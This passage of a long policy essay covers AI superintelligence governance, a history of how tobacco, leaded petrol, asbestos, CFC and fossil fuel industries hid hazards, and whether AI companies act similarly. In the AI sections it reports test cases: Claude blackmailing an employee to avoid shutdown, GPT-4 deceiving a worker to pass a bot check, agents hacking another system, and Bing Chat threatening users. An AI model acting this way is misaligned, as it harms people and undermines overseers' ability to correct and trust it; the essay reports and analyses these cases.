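InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies' scores on this measure are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious problem, because reasoning was the advance that persuaded Ball that AI had become more dangerous. A model could become much better at hacking without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, so the other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside it would matter a great deal.

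OpenAI has not suggested a number for any threshold, so nobody can say what this proposal would have stopped in 2026. The company has also not said who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested similar ideas, including a yearly limit on the growth of AI's abilities and an international inspectorate, but neither of these existed three and a half years later.

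Still, this is the closest a leading developer has come to the campaigners' position, since it would limit what AI can do as well as how fast it improves. The main difference is that OpenAI expects the limit to keep rising. Altman thinks the public will soon have to choose how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Someone who wants a permanent ban would reject any AI that surpasses human intelligence.

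### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord calls for four layers of protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies would monitor their models during training and use, an internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and a board committee would oversee the process.

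The accord calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. But OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a promise to prevent such attacks would probably have made little difference. Outside auditors might have helped if they had examined the test in advance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a standard testing method, which would let each company choose undemanding ones.

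The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company for ignoring it. A company's board could enforce it, but the board also has a duty to shareholders, who may lose money if a rival releases its model first. An earlier scheme, which Trump ordered in June, lets officials examine new models before release, but it is also voluntary.

### Promises that companies can change

Companies can weaken their voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said governments had acted more slowly than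 it had hoped.

These reasons are plausible, and some people who want a worldwide pause share them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with Alexander about whether companies should stop alone. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. He argues that if the most careful companies had already left the race, the others would build superintelligence without them. thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

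But a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic removed its promise in those circumstances. It explained that competition stops any one company from halting alone, which is also the fourth premise in the case for a ban. The February change is therefore good evidence that safety commitments need to be legally binding, though the law could require pacing instead of a ban.

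Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. The companies can reverse all of these decisions without anyone else's approval.

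In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the larger promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for deciding this, and the people deciding would have enormous sums at stake.

### Where pacing and a conditional ban meet

Under the strictest form of pacing, officials could block a model until its developer showed it was safe enough. If no developer ever did this for superintelligence, the result would be the same as a conditional ban. Amodei's waiting period could have a similar effect if officials kept extending it.

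Both policies also need ways to check what companies and foreign governments are doing. The AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked for help developing such tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Supporters of a ban could back the request as easily as supporters of pacing.

In the short term, pacing could restrict companies more than the Statement would. Amodei's rules would apply to the next frontier model, whereas a ban on superintelligence would not affect that model unless it seemed likely to outperform all humans. thezvi similarly argues that if some critics of a ban are right that superintelligence is many years away, the ban would hardly affect AI development until then.

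The policies differ most when the evidence is unclear. A conditional ban keeps superintelligence illegal in that case. Under pacing, development continues unless a model fails a specific test or officials find the risk unacceptable, so it could continue despite a danger that nobody knows how to test for. Pacing also has no agreed stopping point. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by keeping dangerous AI below a certain level of ability, but he does not know a good way to cap the speed of progress.

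Amodei has two objections to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he thinks AI can be safe and will bring great benefits. thezvi, repeating a request by Alexander, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that applied to everyone. An enforceable worldwide ban should be acceptable to Amodei if his main worry is China, but he would have to oppose it if the benefits matter more to him.

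## How did tobacco and other industries hide hazards?

In 1954 America's cigarette companies promised to put their customers' health before everything else, but then spent more than forty years denying that smoking caused cancer. Other industries have used the same deny-and-delay playbook. They dispute the evidence of harm and call for more research, which postpones regulation. Historians can follow the method more closely in tobacco than in any other industry because lawsuits have forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents.

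### The evidence of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the increase, and some doctors suspected car fumes or coal smoke. Two large studies in 1950 pointed to cigarettes.

The American researchers Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham collected 684 cases of lung cancer, according to the British Medical Journal's editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950). Among the men with the most common types, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of similar hospital patients without lung cancer. About half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the patients without it.

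*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. That makes about 323 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and 23 among the others. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that smoking multiplied the risk by about 14. The same calculation for Wynder and Graham's men gives 13. Neither estimate is precise, because so few of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but two separate teams had found a very large effect of about the same size.

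Interviewers might have questioned people harder about smoking if they thought those people had lung cancer. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had the disease. Those patients reported smoking about as much as everyone else without lung cancer. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

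Doll and Hill openly acknowledged that they could not explain why patients who inhaled seemed no more likely to have cancer than those who did not, and that nobody knew which substance in the smoke was responsible. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who became a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers, later emphasized the result on inhaling. He suggested that the same genes might make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer. Doll and Hill had considered a common cause of this kind but could not think of a plausible one.

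### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

In December 1952 Reader's Digest told its millions of readers about the research in an article called "Cancer by the carton". A year later the heads of the big tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. The historian Allan Brandt told the podcast Bully Pulpit that six chief executives attended, while the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 2009 ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* lists the presidents of five companies.

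The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and agreed not to compete on safety. According to the firm's planning memorandum, none of them would claim that a filter or a special tobacco made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". A company would normally want to advertise a less harmful cigarette, but smokers would have learned from the advertisements that cigarettes were harmful.

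John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health. Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill did not expect advertising to restore confidence, because people knew that advertisers were selling something. People trusted scientists to be disinterested, so Hill advised the companies to take control of the science, and his staff looked for researchers who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

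On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. It appeared in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The companies wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for independent research.

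The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, distributed the industry's research money. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million to fund nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of tobacco on health. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They favoured research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a Mississippi trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

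The tobacco companies probably borrowed some of these methods from the sugar industry, because they hired one of its scientists. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further and credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. The tobacco companies used them on a larger scale and for longer.

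### What the companies knew

How dishonest the Frank Statement was depends on what its signatories believed in 1954. According to the table of contents of Kessler (2006), *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the main American court ruling on the industry, scientists had not yet reached a consensus before 1964 that smoking caused serious disease, but the companies privately recognised that the evidence was growing. In 1954, then, a company could honestly have told smokers that the link was unproven, but not that it believed cigarettes were harmless if its own chemists were finding reasons to think otherwise. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief summarising the court's findings, states that the companies had already identified many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

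Most scientific doubt was gone ten years later. The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed ten experts to review the research, after letting the tobacco industry object to any of the candidates. In January 1964 they reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to get it as a non-smoker. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, the risks became generally established internationally with this report and a British one from 1962.

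The tobacco companies kept saying that whether smoking was harmful was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive said the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, had written privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the best-known description of the strategy, "Doubt is our product". Its writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew.

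The evidence that the D.C. Circuit reviewed covers much more than cancer.

| Subject | What the companies knew | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Smoking causes lung cancer and other illnesses | The link is an open question |
| Nicotine | It is addictive, and cigarette design controls the dose | It is not addictive, and we do not control the dose |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Smokers inhale more deeply or smoke more to get enough nicotine | Low-tar brands are less harmful |
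| Second-hand smoke | It endangers non-smokers | The evidence is doubtful |
| Young people | Companies aim marketing at them | Companies do not aim marketing at them |

Low-tar cigarettes may have most harmed the people who were trying to protect themselves. Many smokers switched to them instead of quitting. For some time, tobacco companies understood better than government regulators why switching would not help.

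### From Congress to the courts

On 14 April 1994, seven tobacco chief executives each told a committee of the US House of Representatives under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. A few weeks later, an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. They had testified only about their beliefs, which prosecutors would have found hard to disprove.

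Documents like these changed the lawsuits. Smokers had been suing since the 1950s, but juries usually decided that they had chosen to take the risk. State governments had a better case in the 1990s because they had paid to treat sick smokers without choosing the risk themselves. One manufacturer, Liggett, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and helped the states sue the others.

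In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. The other four had already settled separately. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but they agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, close their joint research council and lobbying institute, and publish their internal documents. They immediately raised their prices by about 45 cents a packet, so smokers paid most of the settlement.

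The federal government brought a separate case under a law against organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public for fifty years. She wrote that they had denied the facts "with enormous skill and sophistication" (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *The RICO case turns 10 today*, 2016). But she rejected the government's accusation that the companies had deliberately held back safer cigarettes.

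The appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. The companies' lawyer told the judges he was not challenging any of her findings of fact, which makes the ruling unusually strong evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The punishment was mild by comparison. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the appeals court ruled during the trial that the law did not allow this. Kessler instead banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies appealed repeatedly, and the corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Notices appeared in shops later.

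### What reduced smoking

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to 11.6% in 2022. In Britain, it fell from 46% in 1974 to about 12% in 2023. A study by Theodore Holford and colleagues (2014) estimated that tobacco control had prevented eight million early deaths in the United States since the Surgeon General's report. Smoking killed more than twice that number of Americans over the same period.

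Taxes are probably the most effective single measure. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries and 5% in poorer ones. French governments roughly tripled the inflation-adjusted price of cigarettes between 1990 and 2005, and consumption per adult halved.

Limits on advertising have a more mixed record. From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give free time to warnings about smoking, and consumption fell. When Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, the free warnings largely disappeared too, and consumption rose for a few years. Later bans were more effective because they also covered sponsorship, posters and shop displays, which left companies fewer other ways to advertise.

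Smoke-free laws protect other people and help smokers quit. In 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces. In a review of 26 studies, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz (2002) found that fully smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of workers who smoked by about four percentage points, and that workers who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Lawsuits also helped by raising prices and showing the public what the companies had known.

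In 2003 the WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005 and now has 183 parties. It commits them to taxes, warnings on packets, smoke-free places and restrictions on advertising. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under the guidelines, officials should meet companies only when necessary, do so openly, and refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. Earlier experience explains these rules. The US National Cancer Institute once invited tobacco companies to help plan a less harmful cigarette, assuming that they wanted one. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes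 did not work. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off laws and gain access to ministers. But Article 5.3 has no international enforcement, and governments apply it very unevenly.

Researchers disagree about how much the convention achieved. Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell faster in those that had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no sign that the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption improved after 2003. Both results could be right, since the measures can work in countries that adopt them while companies sell more cigarettes elsewhere. The WHO estimates that about a third of adults used tobacco in 2000 and a fifth in 2024. Because the population grew, the number of users fell much less, from 1.38 billion to 1.2 billion.

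### Attempts to ban cigarettes

No treaty has banned cigarettes worldwide, and more than 70 years after the Frank Statement they are legal to sell in almost every country. Tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year.

National and local bans have a poor record. Fifteen American states banned cigarette sales between the 1890s and the 1920s, and all had repealed their bans by 1927. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004 but continued to let people import small amounts for their own use. Smugglers supplied the rest from India. In 2020 the government feared that smugglers would also bring in Covid-19, so it allowed sales again, and it ended the ban permanently the next year. South Africa banned cigarette sales for almost five months in 2020, and most smokers bought them illegally at much higher prices.

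A generational ban is meant to avoid this problem. It leaves existing smokers alone and forbids sales to anyone born after a certain date, so the legal market slowly disappears.

| Place | Who could never legally buy tobacco | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | People born from 2009 | Parliament passed the law in 2022; a new government repealed it in February 2024, before it took effect |
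| Maldives | People born from 2007 | In force since November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | People born from 2009 | The Commons passed the bill in March 2025, with the ban to start in January 2027 |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | People born from 2000 | In force since 2021; the state's highest court upheld it in 2024 |

New Zealand's repeal was a political decision and is not evidence that the policy would have failed. The new finance minister said revenue from tobacco sales would help pay for tax cuts. None of these laws is old enough to show whether a generation can grow up without starting to smoke.

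### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley fell ill from it in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the additive in front of reporters.

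Health experts warned the government in 1925 that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Executives replied that nobody had shown this, and that motorists needed the additive. They knew alcohol also prevented knocking, because Midgley had demonstrated it, but they could not patent alcohol and control its sale. For about forty years, most research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the industry. He argued that lead was naturally present in the body and did no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

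The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce pollution. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Governments ended its use on the road through their own laws, without a treaty banning it, and with help from a United Nations partnership that advised poorer countries and their refineries. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

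### Asbestos

Asbestos resists fire and is cheap, so builders used it in roofs, pipe insulation and much else. In 1930 a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found that about a quarter had scarred lungs, and that those who had worked with the dust longer were more likely to be ill. Britain introduced dust controls the next year.

American asbestos manufacturers preferred to keep quiet about the hazards of their product. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at the largest producer, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. The companies paid for research at a laboratory in New York State on condition that they could approve the results before publication, and the published version left out the tumours found in mice. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960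 South African doctors linked it to mesothelioma, a rare cancer that can appear decades after exposure. Lawsuits drove Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982.

Glass fibre, mineral wool and other materials can replace asbestos in nearly all its uses. More than 60 countries have banned asbestos, beginning with Iceland in 1983. The United States tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the rule two years later because regulators had not properly considered less burdensome options. In 2024, American regulators banned chrysotile, the only type still used there, but gave some companies up to 12 years to comply.

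There is still no worldwide ban on asbestos. Since 2006, countries have tried to add chrysotile asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention, which would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent. Adding a substance requires consensus, so Russia, Kazakhstan and a few other countries have been able to block it every time. Mines still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, and the WHO estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year.

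### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans because they are not flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFC makers learned of this at about the same time as everyone else, so they had not been hiding it.

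CFC producers disputed the theory that their chemicals damaged the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, told newspaper readers in 1975 that the theory was unproven, but promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed less likely.

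In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont accepted the need for international limits on CFCs. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50% cut in CFC production. In March 1988, after a NASA-led panel confirmed that ozone was declining, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, so that rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

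A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest of them could expect to sell the replacements. Historians disagree about how much this influenced DuPont, but the prospect of those sales certainly made a ban less costly for the company. The treaty also limited trade with countries that stayed out and paid for poorer members to change their equipment. Every country has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC. Others traced these largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

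### Fossil fuels

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told the company's senior managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon fitted a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide over the ocean and hired researchers to build climate models.

Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared all the known forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. They judged between 63% and 83% of the forecasts accurate. On average, the company's scientists forecast warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched later measurements and the forecasts of independent researchers. They also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

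The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the climate, compared with 12% of its paid opinion articles in the New York Times. ExxonMobil accused them of choosing documents selectively and of confusing Exxon with Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes repeated the analysis for each company and found that both had misled the public.

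ExxonMobil's scientists published many of their climate results in academic journals, whereas tobacco companies kept much of their research secret. ExxonMobil deceived the general public by telling it something different from what its scientists had published. No court has issued a ruling comparable to Kessler's. In 2019 a New York judge decided that the state had failed to prove that ExxonMobil misled its investors, but that case was about how the company estimated future costs, not its statements on climate science.

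Nothing can yet replace fossil fuels as completely as new chemicals replaced CFCs. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper, but coal, oil and gas still provide about 80% of the world's energy. In 2023 nearly every government agreed to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems, but the agreement included no deadline or ban.

### What the cases have in common

In all five industries, companies disputed or played down the danger after outsiders had good reason to worry, and usually asked for more research. That research was slow because most of the harm took a long time to appear. Lung cancer and mesothelioma take decades to develop, so a company could truthfully say that most of its customers or workers were still healthy, and could sell much more before the deaths appeared in the statistics.

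A company that asks for more evidence is not necessarily hiding something. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Manufacturers campaigned against the ban, and Congress stopped it. Scientists later found that the tumours arose in a way that does not apply to people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. Judging the industry only by its tactics would have led to the wrong conclusion. The case against the tobacco companies rests instead on the difference between their public statements and their private documents. Historians also know most about industries that lost in court, so the famous cases probably make companies that deny hazards seem dishonest more often than they are.

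Proof that an industry deceived the public has had little effect on whether its product was banned. Tobacco companies' deceit is the best documented, but they still sell cigarettes almost everywhere, while the most complete ban fell on CFCs, whose makers had the least to hide. Good substitutes partly explain the difference, but asbestos has them too and is not banned worldwide. CFC producers could sell the replacements, whereas countries that mine asbestos would lose an export industry, which they can protect by withholding their consent under a treaty that requires consensus. Cigarettes are also hard to ban because more than a billion people use tobacco and many cannot easily stop.

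| Hazard | What companies knew, and when | What they said | Substitutes | Worldwide ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Growing evidence of cancer from the 1950s; addiction by 1963 | The link was unproven; nicotine was not addictive | None that satisfied most smokers | No |
| Leaded petrol | Lead poisoned workers by 1923–24 | It was safe for the public at normal levels | Alcohol from the start; better refining later | Ended on roads by 2021 through national laws |
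| Asbestos | Lung disease by the 1930s | Very little; they suppressed research | Good for nearly all uses | No; more than 60 national bans |
| CFCs | No known secret knowledge; public warning in 1974 | The theory was unproven | Available by the late 1980s | Yes, by treaty, with few exemptions |
| Fossil fuels | Probable warming by 1977 | The science was uncertain | Good for some uses, incomplete for others | No |

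## Do AI companies behave as tobacco companies did?

People who want AI companies regulated often accuse them of copying the tobacco industry. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a podcast interview published by the Future of Life Institute on 20 February 2026, Andrea Miotti argues for a ban and discusses industry lobbying and comparisons with tobacco regulation. Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, had already told Congress in 2020 that his old company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" in pursuit of profit. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) applied the comparison to AI, citing the companies' lobbying and their influence in universities.

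Dario Amodei has also made the comparison, although he runs one of the AI companies. In a November 2025 interview with the American programme 60 Minutes, he warned that AI developers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers and did not disclose them. He was explaining why developers should be open about risks, and did not call for a ban.

The accusation combines five claims: that AI companies hide dangers they know about, pay for favorable research, manufacture doubt, lobby against rules and punish their critics. A company could do some of these things without doing the others.

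### Hiding a known danger

The tobacco companies' worst offence was to deny in public what they had accepted in private. The leading AI developers have done almost the opposite on the risk of extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, whereas no cigarette company's president signed anything comparable in the 1950s.

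AI companies also publish evidence against their own products. A system card is a report that a developer releases with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what went wrong. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight and so got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

Anthropic disclosed a more alarming result from a test of its model Claude. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, its researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional firm. Claude found messages revealing that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also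 resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after some changes. The company has also reported that Claude was used by criminals, North Korea and hackers it believed were backed by China.

These disclosures have gaps. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Publication was voluntary at the time, so a company could publish only the test results that made it look responsible.

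A lack of incriminating memos is not strong evidence of innocence either. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that companies should not let engineers describe dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. When Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology and tobacco industries in 2021, no lawsuit had uncovered technology company documents comparable to the tobacco ones.

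One reason to give AI companies less credit for their warnings is that calling an AI product dangerously powerful may attract customers, whereas a cigarette company that called its product deadly could only lose them. CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He replied that outsiders can already verify some of his claims and that others depend on the future. The distinction is fair, because other researchers can repeat the blackmail test but can't check a forecast of extinction in the same way.

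AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* says that cigarette executives answered every finding by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk openly about existential risk as part of a "radically new strategy". If this is correct, AI companies may be just as self-interested as tobacco companies were, but they are not hiding the danger that supporters of a ban care about most.

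### Paying for research

Abdalla and Abdalla examined whether technology companies' money could influence academics as tobacco money once did. They checked the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for any grant or award from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked for other financial ties, such as a past job, internship or doctoral scholarship.

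| Professors | Grant or award from a company | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out everyone whose CV did not give enough information. For grants, that was 118 of the 267 professors. The share among all 267 would be 29% if none of those 118 had taken company money and 73% if all of them had.

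Professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have a grant than other AI researchers, so there is no sign in the figures that companies singled out the academics who were judging them. Technology companies have a commercial reason to fund computer science, because they use the results and hire the graduates. The study did not check whether professors with company money reached friendlier conclusions than those without it, which is the most important comparison.

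Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a researcher who needs grants will drift towards questions that the funder likes, even if nobody asks for this. They do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. Their best evidence of deliberate steering concerns Google's own staff. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, and made them consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain subjects. Google has also accepted that funding can bias research. It dismissed a critical report on its payments to academics because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group behind it.

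Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco for the comparison because of how academics responded to early drafts. These readers could not see how company money might affect their work, but became more receptive once the example of tobacco had provoked a "negative gut reaction". That reaction is effective at getting attention, but it is not evidence about AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death is much easier to attribute to smoking than to an algorithm.

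Unlike the tobacco industry's research council, Anthropic pays for work on the dangers of its product. It has about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI. Their work is useful, but the researchers are employees, and the company decides what they may publish.

### Manufacturing doubt

Casper and colleagues argue that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can serve the same purpose as the tobacco industry's calls for more research. They quote three unnamed speakers and ask readers to guess which industry each was discussing. The first, a cancer doctor, told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The second quotation is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that current evidence did not justify a precaution in California's AI bill SB 1047. The third is from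 a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

The statements sound alike, but people also use such language when a danger is not real, as in the campaign to keep saccharin legal. Lofgren is also a legislator, so her words are not those of an AI company. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people by quotations out of context, and they describe those who want more evidence as a varied group who often disagree.

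Their other, more damaging example is a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that strict AI laws should meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not mention that five of them had ties to companies that such laws might affect. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were. Casper and colleagues do not claim that any company commissioned the article, but as with tobacco, readers could not tell who had money at stake.

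Those who dismiss the risk of extinction are mostly different people from those who warn about it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of AI threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. Both have worked for organisations that profit from AI, but nothing public suggests that either privately believes the opposite. Tobacco executives, by contrast, expressed doubts about the danger even though their own scientists had already answered those doubts.

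Some in the industry think the campaigners are the ones misleading the public. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. It accuses other groups of surveying the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Testing messages is normal in politics, and a message that tests well may still be true. But the objection is reasonable if a group publicises a harm it doesn't take seriously itself.

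The closest parallel to the tobacco industry's tactics is in how companies defend products people already use. When a lawsuit accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive systems, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products, according to AlgorithmWatch. An industry can therefore deny harm it may be causing now while warning of much greater harm in the future.

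### Counting influence in the news

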